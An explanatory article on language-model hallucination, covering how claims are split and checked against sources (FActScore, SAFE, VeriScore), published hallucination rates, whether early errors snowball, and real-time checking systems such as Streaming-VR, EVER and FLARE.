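# Checking a language model's claims as it writes, and training it against hallucination

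## Hallucinations, claims and the usual way of checking them

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported. Examples include wrong dates, invented citations and details in a summary that don't appear in the original. Developers mainly respond by adding components that check claims while the model is still writing, and by training models to make fewer false claims. Both approaches require a way to tell hallucinations from correct statements, and many current methods developed from a procedure that researchers built for grading finished answers.

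A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "Marie Curie was born in", most of the probability falls on "Warsaw", because the training text contains that continuation many times. After the same phrase about an obscure provincial painter, the probability may spread over dozens of towns. The software still picks one, and the sentence sounds as assured as the one about Curie. No step checks either birthplace against a record. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) attributes some hallucinations to models learning statistical correlations from their training text rather than grounded facts. Training also tends to reward guessing over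 admitting ignorance.

A model's accuracy therefore varies with the subject, while its fluency stays constant. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked ChatGPT for short biographies and paid fact-checkers to compare them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported about 80% of the statements about the most frequently mentioned people and 16% of those about the most obscure. Length also affects accuracy, though less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that the supported share in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they planted a false birth date in the opening sentence, but the rest of the biography was no less accurate (91.2% supported, against 90.8% without the planted error). They prefer the explanation that a model uses its well-attested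 facts first and has to fill a longer text with less reliable ones.

### What counts as a hallucination

A model's statement can conflict with a document that the user supplied, or with facts about the world. If a leaflet gives a dose of 5 mg and the model's summary gives 50 mg, the summary contradicts the document. If a model writes, with no document at hand, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it contradicts the facts. Researchers call agreement with the document faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. A statement can have one without the other. If an article misprints Curie's birth year as 1876, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, and correcting the year to 1867 would make it true but unfaithful. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) labels each claim separately for both.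 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction. According to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), it measures factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", such as inventing the contents of a file or claiming access to a tool that the model lacks.

The difference between a false claim and an unsupported one also matters. "Marie Curie died in Paris" is false because she died in a sanatorium at Passy, in the French Alps. "Marie Curie had a book of Polish poems beside her bed when she died" would be unsupported if a search found no evidence for or against it.

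In practice the second kind is far more common. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) took 320 claims from models' answers, ran a Google search for each and asked three annotators to compare the claim with the results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. The annotators could not decide on the remaining 42% or so, usually because no result addressed some part of the claim. Like most checking systems, Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and undecided claims into one class, "unsupported". Some claims in that class are true. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all about little-known people, and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about a memoir that Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention.

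### Claims, checkers and error measures

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and an atomic claim asserts a single fact. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) gives the example "Harry was born in London in 1980", which contains two atomic claims, one about the place and one about the year. An entity is a checkable item in a text, such as a name, date, place or citation. The generator is the model that writes the answer. A checker is any component that judges whether a claim is true or supported. It may be a second language model, an ordinary program or a small classifier that reads the generator's internal state. Evidence is outside material, such as search results, that a checker compares a claim against.

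Checkers also make mistakes, and four measures describe them. In a hypothetical example, a set of answers contains 100 claims, 20 of which are hallucinations. The checker gives each claim a suspicion score of high, medium or low.

| Suspicion score | Hallucinations | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 4 |
| Medium | 5 | 12 |
| Low | 3 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the operator flags only claims with a high score. Recall, the share of hallucinations that the checker flags, is then 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false positive rate, the share of correct claims that it flags, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations, is 12 out of 16, or 75%. If the operator also flags medium scores, recall rises to 85%, but the false positive rate rises to 20% and precision falls to 52%.

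AUC describes the scores before anyone chooses a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct claim, with ties counting half. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The hallucination has the higher score in 1,232 of them and ties in 300, so the AUC is (1,232 + 150) / 1,600, or 0.86. A checker that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A checker with an AUC of 0.86 can still raise many false alarms, as this one does at one of the two thresholds above, because AUC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

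### Checking a finished answer

The standard procedure comes from Min and colleagues, who named it FActScore. It has four steps.

1. A program splits the answer into sentences and passes each one to a language model, with instructions to list its atomic claims.
2. For each claim, a retrieval system fetches five passages of up to 256 tokens each from the Wikipedia page of the person concerned.
3. A second model call receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The program compares the probabilities of the two words or, where the provider does not reveal them, reads the word that the model wrote.
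4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

For an answer y with a set of atomic claims A, the score is f(y) = (claims in A that the source supports) / (all claims in A). Min and colleagues call this score factual precision. "Supported share" is a clearer name, because the score describes an answer and is unrelated to the precision of a checker. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it did not decline.

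The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they satisfy these assumptions fairly well. The formula also favours caution, since a model that writes two safe sentences can score higher than one that writes a full page. Song and colleagues therefore combine P, the share of claims that are supported, with coverage, R = min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims that models produce in that domain. The combined score is 2PR/(P + R).

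FActScore's reliance on a single Wikipedia page causes errors. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty includes the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore counts the claim as unsupported because the actor's page doesn't confirm it, although the film's page does. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead of a single page and adds two steps before the search. One model call rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, turning "She died in Paris" into "Marie Curie died in Paris". Another decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. Then, five times by default, a model writes a search query and the program runs it. A final model call gives the verdict. Song and colleagues found that the relevance step also discards claims that a checker could have verified. Their own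 system, VeriScore, drops both extra steps. It includes the neighbouring sentences when it has a model split the text into claims, so that the model resolves pronouns in the same step, and it runs one search per claim.

This three-sentence biography is an example: "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in Paris in 1934 with a book of Polish poems beside her bed." The first sentence contains three atomic claims (physicist, Warsaw, 1867), the second two and the third three. Wikipedia supports six of the eight. It contradicts Paris, and we assume it doesn't mention the poems. Both claims count as unsupported, so the supported share is 6/8, or 75%, and the wrong place of death lowers it as much as the unverifiable book does. If every claim passes SAFE's relevance step, the work involved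 is as follows.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls to split the text | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model calls to rewrite claims | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Model calls to judge relevance | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Model calls to write queries | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Model calls for verdicts | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **All model calls** | **11** | **67** | **11** |
| Searches | 8 (Wikipedia) | 40 (Google) | 8 (Google) |

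Real answers are longer. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that VeriScore finds 23 claims to check in an average answer of 14 sentences, and that processing the answer takes 37 model calls, 23 searches and about 100 seconds. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took nearly 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when its steps ran one after another, while FActScore took 40 seconds and cost $0.02.

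SAFE's extra work makes it more accurate than FActScore. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with free use of the internet label 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority label on 84% of them and FActScore on 70%. Their own method, BAFE, reached 89% in about seven minutes per answer. It consults Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia does not support. Zhao and colleagues tested only biographies and were evaluating their own method, but their result suggests that five searches per claim are more than the task needs.

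A checker that is meant to change an answer has to judge single claims correctly, and the original FActScore results were weaker on single claims than on the overall score. Min and colleagues reported that their automatic estimate of the overall score came within 2 percentage points of the human one. This holds only for the best variant on each generator, and a missed hallucination and a false alarm cancel out in the overall score. For single claims, they measured how well the checker picked out unsupported ones with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With ChatGPT as the checker and Wikipedia passages as evidence, F1 was 87.5% on biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, but 65.8% on those by the search-based service PerplexityAI, where unsupported claims were rarer. Today's checkers use much stronger models but still extract, search and judge in the same sequence. *Only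 Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

### How often current models hallucinate

Published rates run from under 1% to 94%, and much of that spread comes from what each test counts.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark tests recall without web search, using 6,000 questions in six domains. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind the benchmark, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate, 17%. The most accurate model, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. The report's chapter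 highlights describe the source of these rates only as "a new accuracy benchmark", which AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* identifies as AA-Omniscience.

A model can have a low rate on this measure without knowing much. As of June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This rate means the model declined to answer almost every question it did not get right.

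A model's error rate can more than double depending on the denominator. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model), gives results on a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages. The model answered 12.1% wrongly and responded "Unsure" to 55.2%, which leaves 32.7% correct if those are the only outcomes. Its error rate is then 12% of all questions, 18% by AA-Omniscience's definition, and 27% of the questions it tried to answer. Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

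OpenAI counts wrong claims in answers to prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and its figures are much lower. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a single major error is enough for a response to be counted. If each claim in a 23-claim answer had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 17% of such answers would contain some error, major or minor. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to count the errors, so the grader's own mistakes also affect the figures. Aigazine does not specify whether GPT-5.2 itself could search, so its 0.8% is hard to compare with the closed-book rates above.

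Search seems to help models get facts right. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports this result from Google's own factuality test. In Min and colleagues' older data, from 2023, Wikipedia supported 71.5% of the claims in biographies by PerplexityAI, which searched the web, and 58.3% of those by ChatGPT, which did not. These were different systems, so search may not account for the whole gap. Even with search, more than a quarter of the claims lacked support.

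## Checking during generation compared with checking afterwards

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore check an answer after it is complete, so a system that finds an error can only add a warning, repair the text or generate a new answer. Some developers therefore check each part of the answer as the model writes it, hoping to correct a wrong sentence before it leads to others.

### What a real-time check is

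A real-time check produces its result while the model is still generating the answer, early enough to change the rest of it. Grading a finished biography isn't a real-time check, even if it takes only half a second, because there is no text left to change. A program that colours doubtful names as the model writes is a real-time check only if the system can also use the results to stop or redirect the model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a paper on errors in mathematical reasoning, makes the same distinction between "post-generation" and "online" verification.

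After a failed check, the system can stop the answer or replace the last sentence. It can also roll back, which means discarding everything written after the error and resuming generation from that point.

Journalists also use the term "real-time fact-checking" for checking live speech, such as a politician's statements during a televised debate. Those fact-checkers can inform the audience but can't control what the politician says next. With a language model, the same operator runs the generator and the checker, so the checker's verdict can affect what the model writes next.

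### The argument for checking early

The case for real-time checks has four premises:

1. Errors come early, while much of the answer is still unwritten.
2. Later text builds on them, so one error leads to others.
3. A checker can catch an error before the generator has written much more.
4. The generator can continue correctly once the system has dealt with the error.

If later text did not build on errors, a system could wait for the full answer and fix each wrong sentence separately.

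Whether errors come early depends on the kind of answer. Models tend to start their answers to yes/no questions with the verdict. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which GPT-4 began 96% of its answers with "Yes" or "No" and ChatGPT began 98% that way. If that first word is wrong, the model has made the error before writing any of the explanation.

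In long descriptive answers, by contrast, claims become less reliable after the opening. In the GPT-4o biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, evidence supported 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in everything after the first. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a steeper decline in open models. For Qwen3-32B on general factual prompts, the estimated share of claims that are hallucinations rises from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% towards the end. Many errors in such answers therefore come when little text remains for a real-time check to protect.

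### Whether later text builds on an error

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college, and the third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. Every number was prime, and the correct answer to every question in the other two sets was no. A model that answered wrongly therefore had to invent something to justify its answer. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

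Zhang and colleagues call such a claim a snowballed hallucination because the model makes it to support an earlier error, but rejects it when the claim appears alone. By their account, the model commits to a verdict in its first word, although the problem takes more steps than it can compute before producing that word, and then writes an explanation consistent with the verdict. For the 2024 conference version, they added Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and reran the test on newer versions of the two OpenAI models. The table gives averages over the three sets.

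| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers whose supporting claim the model rejected separately |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, spring 2023 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 94% |
| ChatGPT, March 2024 | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 93% |

The error rates are high partly because every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a model that leans towards the other answer fails almost every question. In March 2024 GPT-4 gave the wrong answer for 494 of the 500 primes. The rerun shows that the effect persisted through a year of model updates, but the same researchers ran it on the same questions.

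The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the first error, because it has no condition in which the same model starts from the correct verdict. The closest test added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, so that the model reasoned before giving its verdict. GPT-4's error rate fell to 4% and ChatGPT's to 9%, while Llama 2's stayed at about 67%. The drop fits the snowballing explanation, but the prompt also lets the model work out the answer before giving it. When Zhang and colleagues combined three problems in one question, both OpenAI models failed more than half of the questions even with the prompt.

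The false birth date that Zhao and colleagues planted in biographies had little effect on what followed. Even in the next sentence, support fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. This may be because most of a biography doesn't depend on the subject's birthday, whereas an explanation has to support its verdict. In biographies without a planted error, an unsupported claim made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), with no significant effect on later claims.

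Chakrabarti found a stronger link between one unsupported claim and the next. He looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and compared what followed each kind. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely, or roughly 50% against 29%. But neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so missing knowledge could explain part of the link. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer word choice after the first error, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. He describes this reduction as an upper limit for a practical system, because the method needs the stronger model at every step. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its labels come from an automatic checker without a human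 spot check.

The clearest causal evidence that earlier errors lead to later ones comes from a task that involves no factual recall. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were affected too, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before replying, were not. In multiple-choice tests, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that over 75% of models' incorrect choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

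Errors therefore spread most where later text has to agree with them, as in a justification or a running total. There is much weaker evidence that an early correction prevents later errors in a biography or any other list of loosely connected facts.

### Catching an error in time and recovering from it

An error can be easier to recognise soon after it appears. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested this in a four-stage pipeline, where each language model reworked the previous one's output. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points from the first stage to the last, as plain facts became parts of a narrative and then conclusions. Checking between stages left 42.2 percentage points fewer hallucinations in the final output than running the same checks at the end. The gain may be smaller within a single answer, because the original wrong sentence normally stays in the text.

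Speed is a problem for thorough checks. VeriScore needs about 7 seconds per sentence, and a model can write several sentences in that time.

Even catching an error promptly doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases where a model had correctly judged a draft solution to be wrong before trying again. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the new attempts still generally resembled the faulty draft, although models in the Nemotron family recovered better.

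Those results favour deleting the error, but deletion can fail too. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studied agents, which are models that act through software tools. Agents repeated a failed call most often when the failed step was removed and they retried from a clean context, and their success rate did not rise. Rollback carries a similar risk in factual answers. A generator that hasn't learned a painter's birthplace will probably guess again unless the system supplies evidence, passes the sentence to a better-informed model or instructs the generator to omit the claim.

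### Streaming-VR

Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, designed Streaming-VR (streaming verification and refinement) to correct an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The generator writes a sentence.
2. A fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, reads the sentence together with the corrected text before it and returns "True" or "False".
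3. If the verdict is "False", GPT-4o rewrites the sentence. It sees the original prompt and any passages that the generator had, but no new evidence.
4. The corrected sentence joins the text against which the checker reads the next one.

Ko and colleagues trained the checker on reference answers in which GPT-4o had paraphrased some sentences and inserted false information into others. The checker judged 86.8% of test sentences correctly on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, and 81.7% on QuoteSum, where answers combine quotations from several sources. Natural hallucinations may be harder to spot than the artificial falsehoods in its training data.

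The comparison method, Full-VR, uses the same verdicts but has GPT-4o rewrite the entire answer if any sentence fails. Ko and colleagues scored ASQA answers from 0 to 100 by combining word overlap with a reference answer and the presence of the correct short answers. The results below are for answers written without supporting passages ("closed-book").

| Generator | Score before checking | Streaming-VR | Full-VR |
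|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.7 | 32.2 | 32.3 |

Mistral's answers reached the same quality with Streaming-VR, which checks during generation, as with Full-VR, which checks afterwards. GPT-4o wrote 68.6 tokens per answer under Streaming-VR and 113.6 under Full-VR, a reduction of 39.6%. The average reduction was 39.8% on ASQA and 31.5% on QuoteSum. Most of the reduction comes from leaving accepted sentences unchanged, which a checker that ran after the answer was complete could also do.

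The experiment did not test the main argument for checking early, which is that correcting an error early can prevent later ones. Ko and colleagues counted tokens and did not run the generator, checker and refiner concurrently, because their access to the models made that impractical. They split complete answers into sentences and fed them through the system in order. The checker read exactly as many tokens as the generator had originally written, so the generator apparently never continued from a corrected sentence. Ko and colleagues timed the correction stage separately, with Llama 3.1 8B as the refiner, and it took 3.07 seconds for an incorrect answer under Streaming-VR and 5.98 seconds under Full-VR.

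As evidence that errors spread, Ko and colleagues report that about 37.6% of incorrect answers contained propagated errors, the average of 26.3% on ASQA and 48.9% on QuoteSum. They counted an answer as containing propagated errors if the checker rejected every sentence from the first error to the end. But a run of false sentences can also arise because the model knows little about the subject. As worded, the definition even includes an answer whose only false sentence is its last.

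#### Why GPT-4o's own answers got worse

GPT-4o scored 35.7 before any correction and about 32 after either method. Ko and colleagues attribute the drop to over-correction, where the system rewrote sentences that were already good. The checker was a much weaker model than the generator and made mistakes on 13% of test sentences. When the checker rejected a correct sentence, GPT-4o had to rewrite it without any new evidence and could make it wrong. Both methods used the same verdicts and refiner, so they lost about the same amount. GPT-4o's answers averaged 100.4 tokens, and Streaming-VR generated 61.9 replacement tokens per answer, which suggests that the checker rejected a large part of what the strongest generator wrote.

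Corrected answers from all three generators scored almost the same, so the refiner largely determined the result. When Ko and colleagues tried smaller refiners on Llama's closed-book answers, the score barely moved from 28.4. It was 28.6 with Mistral as the refiner, 28.8 with Llama, and 28.2 with Llama as both checker and refiner.

GPT-4o answering directly scored higher than any of these combinations. Correcting Mistral's answers with Streaming-VR used about a third fewer GPT-4o output tokens than a direct GPT-4o answer, but scored 3.4 points lower. Full-VR used more GPT-4o output tokens than the direct answer and also scored lower.

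### Blocking and asynchronous checks

A blocking check makes the generator wait until one sentence has been checked before it starts the next. EVER, which compares each sentence with retrieved evidence, works this way. An asynchronous check runs while the generator continues, and interrupts it only if a claim fails. *Catch It Where It Happens* describes asynchronous checks of algebra that run on a CPU while the model keeps writing on a GPU. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to a single model that produces private thoughts and a public reply at the same time, and the private thoughts can pause the reply.

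Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each of which takes 2 seconds to write and 1.5 seconds to check. With blocking checks, the answer takes 10 × (2 + 1.5) = 35 seconds. With asynchronous checks that all pass, the generator finishes after 20 seconds and the last verdict arrives 1.5 seconds later, for a total of 21.5 seconds.

If the third sentence fails an asynchronous check, the result arrives at 7.5 seconds, when the generator is partway through the fourth. The system discards that fragment and resumes from the third sentence. If everything then passes, the answer is ready at 25 seconds. The table compares this with checking all ten sentences in parallel after the answer is complete.

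| Design | All sentences pass | Third sentence fails once |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 35 s | 38.5 s |
| Asynchronous | 21.5 s | 25 s |
| Afterwards, replacing only the third sentence | 21.5 s | 25 s |
| Afterwards, rewriting everything from the third sentence | 21.5 s | 39 s |

Asynchronous checks, which run while the model is still writing, save time over parallel checks of a complete answer when later sentences depend on an error and the system has to rewrite them too. How much time they save depends on how many sentences the error affects. They finish no sooner if every sentence passes, or if the system can replace the wrong sentence alone.

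The example also assumes that checks are faster than writing. If each check took 7 seconds and only one could run at a time, the last verdict would arrive after 72 seconds. Running the checks in parallel would cut that to 27 seconds, but the verdict on the first sentence would still arrive while the generator was writing the fifth. Probes, the small classifiers that read the generator's internal state, avoid most of this delay. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses them to flag invented names and dates as the model writes.

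### Objections to checking unfinished text

An unfinished sentence may not yet contain a complete claim. "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in" is neither true nor false until the next word, which could be "Chemistry" or "Physics". A checker that compares claims with evidence therefore has to wait for a complete claim, and most wait for the end of the sentence. If the sentence contains several claims, the generator may by then have written later ones that depend on the first.

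Later text can also change the meaning of earlier text. An answer might begin "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" and continue "That is a popular belief, but it is wrong." A blocking check would reject the first sentence before the model wrote the second. The same problem arises in reasoning, where a model may assume something false to disprove it. Waiting for another sentence or two gives the checker more context, but also leaves real errors uncorrected for longer.

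Many chat services display text as the model writes it, so a system cannot withdraw a claim unnoticed once the reader has seen it. A visible correction may be acceptable for a wrong date, but less so for a wrong dose that someone has already acted on. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) similarly notes that a filter that waits for the complete response cannot stop unsafe content from reaching users if the service has already displayed it.

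The service can instead hold each sentence back until it passes the check. In the ten-sentence example with asynchronous checks, the first sentence would appear after 3.5 seconds and the rest at intervals of 2 seconds, so the reader would stay 1.5 seconds behind the generator. A service that checked only the finished answer would have to withhold the whole answer for 21.5 seconds to give the same protection. Checking during generation has this advantage even if errors don't snowball, but the checker may still judge a sentence before the next one qualifies it.

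## Checking sentences against retrieved evidence

Streaming-VR corrected sentences without looking anything up, so its refiner could only replace one guess with another. Other systems search for evidence while the model is still writing its answer, some to check the sentence it has just written and others to write the next one.

### EVER, step by step

Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) describe *EVER* (real-time verification and rectification), a system that checks every sentence before the generator starts the next one.

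1. The generator writes one sentence.
2. A model call lists the checkable items in it, such as dates, numbers, jobs and places. Kang and colleagues call these items "concepts". The instructions exclude the main subject and anything subjective.
3. For each concept, another call writes a yes/no question that contains no pronouns and so makes sense on its own.
4. A further call answers each question with "True", "False" or "Not Enough Information", after writing out its reasoning. In one version of EVER the model answers from memory. In another, the program runs a Google search and the model answers from the results.
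5. If an answer is "False", the model corrects the sentence to match the evidence. If an answer is "Not Enough Information", the model rewrites the whole sentence, with feedback on which item caused the problem.
6. EVER checks the new sentence in the same way. If an item still lacks evidence, EVER marks the sentence "not sure" in a long answer, or declines to answer a short question.

The checks on one sentence run in parallel. In the version that relies on memory, the model is given no Wikipedia text, but the program starts each answer with "According to Wikipedia" to help the model recall text from its training data.

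Kang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a draft sentence that says Shin Jea-hwan is an artistic gymnast who was born on November 2, 1998, and raised by travelling circus performers. Suppose the search results confirm his sport, give a different birth date and don't mention his family.

| Concept | Question | Answer | What EVER does |
|---|---|---|---|
| artistic gymnast | Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast? | True | Keeps it |
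| November 2, 1998 | Was Shin Jea-hwan born on November 2, 1998? | False | Replaces the date with the one in the evidence |
| travelling circus performers | Did travelling circus performers raise Shin Jea-hwan? | Not Enough Information | Rewrites the sentence |

The simplest successful rewrite would remove the mention of the circus. If the model kept it, the second check would also find no evidence, and the sentence would get the "not sure" mark. The generator would then write its second sentence with the corrected first sentence in its context.

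### How much the evidence adds, and how much the timing

Kang and colleagues tested EVER on 183 biographies and scored them with FActScore. Each figure is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. The models are now old, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the absolute numbers.

| Generator | No check | EVER from memory | EVER with search | Retrieval before writing, no check | Retrieval before writing, then EVER with search |
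|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 46.7 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3 | 47.5 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 75.2 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 95.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the retrieved evidence. Self-questioning without search removed about 16% of Llama 2 7B's unsupported claims and 12% of GPT-3.5's. With search, it removed 63% and 80%.

The fifth column shows retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which does no checking. The program retrieves passages once, puts them in the prompt and lets the model write. RAG beat EVER with search, which checks each sentence against evidence, on both Llama models and came within two points of it on GPT-3.5. Combining the two methods worked best and helped the weaker models more.

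The effect of timing is harder to isolate. Kang and colleagues compare EVER with an earlier method that searches for evidence and then edits the complete answer. The earlier method raised Llama 2 7B's score only from 36.8 to 37.8, and they attribute EVER's much larger gain to its sentence-by-sentence design. But the earlier method is also designed to preserve the original text, and it probably changed very little, given the one-point gain. Chain-of-Verification is a closer match. It drafts a whole answer, writes questions about it, answers them separately and then revises. On Llama 65B without search, it scored 71.4 and EVER scored 72.9. Kang and colleagues took the 71.4 from another paper, so differences in prompts could explain the gap.

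Timing should matter more in reasoning, where later steps build on earlier ones. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine several facts, EVER with search answered 42.3% correctly. CRITIC, which also uses a search engine but corrects the chain of reasoning as a whole, answered 40.3% correctly. That is a small advantage on a task that should favour early checks. Neither comparison is decisive, because neither applies EVER's own checking questions and searches to finished answers.

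FActScore may also overrate EVER, because cautious answers score higher and the easiest way to pass EVER's second check is to drop an unsupported claim.

Kang and colleagues examined 300 "Not Enough Information" verdicts by hand. In 65% of them, the search results didn't address the claim. In 15% the evidence was relevant but required a further inference, and in 9% the claim was a matter of opinion, such as whether a footballer had left "a lasting impact". The remaining 11% were mistakes, where the evidence did support or contradict the claim. This verdict is therefore weak evidence that a sentence is false. Repeating the cycle of checks and rewrites hardly helped. GPT-3.5 scored 94.5 after one round, 95.2 after three and 93.8 after four.

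EVER is also too slow for most readers, although it counts as a real-time check. With GPT-3.5, a biography took an average of 142 seconds with search and 115 seconds when the program had also retrieved passages beforehand.

### Searching when the model is unsure

EVER looks up every concept, even those the generator would get right without searching. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed searching only when the generator seems uncertain. Their method, FLARE, drafts the next sentence and checks the probability the generator gave each token. It accepts the draft if every probability is at least θ, a threshold the operator sets. Otherwise it searches, discards the draft and has the generator write the sentence again with the results in its prompt. Raising θ from 0 to 1 takes FLARE from never searching to searching for every sentence.

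The draft also supplies the search query, so an error in the draft can produce misleading search results. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", but he attended the University of Delaware. A search for the full sentence may return pages about Pennsylvania. FLARE can remove the low-probability words and search for "Joe Biden attended", or have a model turn the doubtful part into a question, "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods performed about equally well.

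Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, with up to 500 examples per dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of these datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that need two linked facts, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" StrategyQA has yes/no questions that call for common sense, such as "Would a pear sink in water?" ASQA, which Ko and colleagues also used for Streaming-VR, has ambiguous questions.

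| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 |
| One search before writing | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 |
| A search at every sentence, with the previous sentence as the query | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 |

These results give another reason to search during generation, besides stopping errors from spreading. The question about Versus doesn't name the founder, so a search on the question alone may not find how that person died. Once the model has written the name, the program can search for it. On ASQA, where one search on the question already finds most of what the answer needs, FLARE added only 1.3 points.

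The choice of search query also mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues searched at every sentence of the 2WikiMultihopQA answers, the model got 48.8% of answers right using the draft of the next sentence as the query, and 39.0% using the previous sentence. Accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA stopped rising once FLARE searched for more than about 60% of sentences, and on StrategyQA it fell beyond 50%, apparently because unneeded passages distracted the model. Kang and colleagues saw a similar effect in short trivia questions, where GPT-3.5 answered 76.7% correctly without passages and 71.3% with passages from the dataset.

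Unlike EVER with search, FLARE accepts a false sentence without a search if the model assigns high probabilities to it. FLARE also doesn't compare the rewritten sentence with the retrieved passages, so it can't catch cases where the model ignores or misreads them. Jiang and colleagues report no significant gain from FLARE on two further datasets, one of short dialogue turns and one of open-ended explanations. They also note that every search interrupts generation and, in a simple implementation, requires the model to process the earlier text again.

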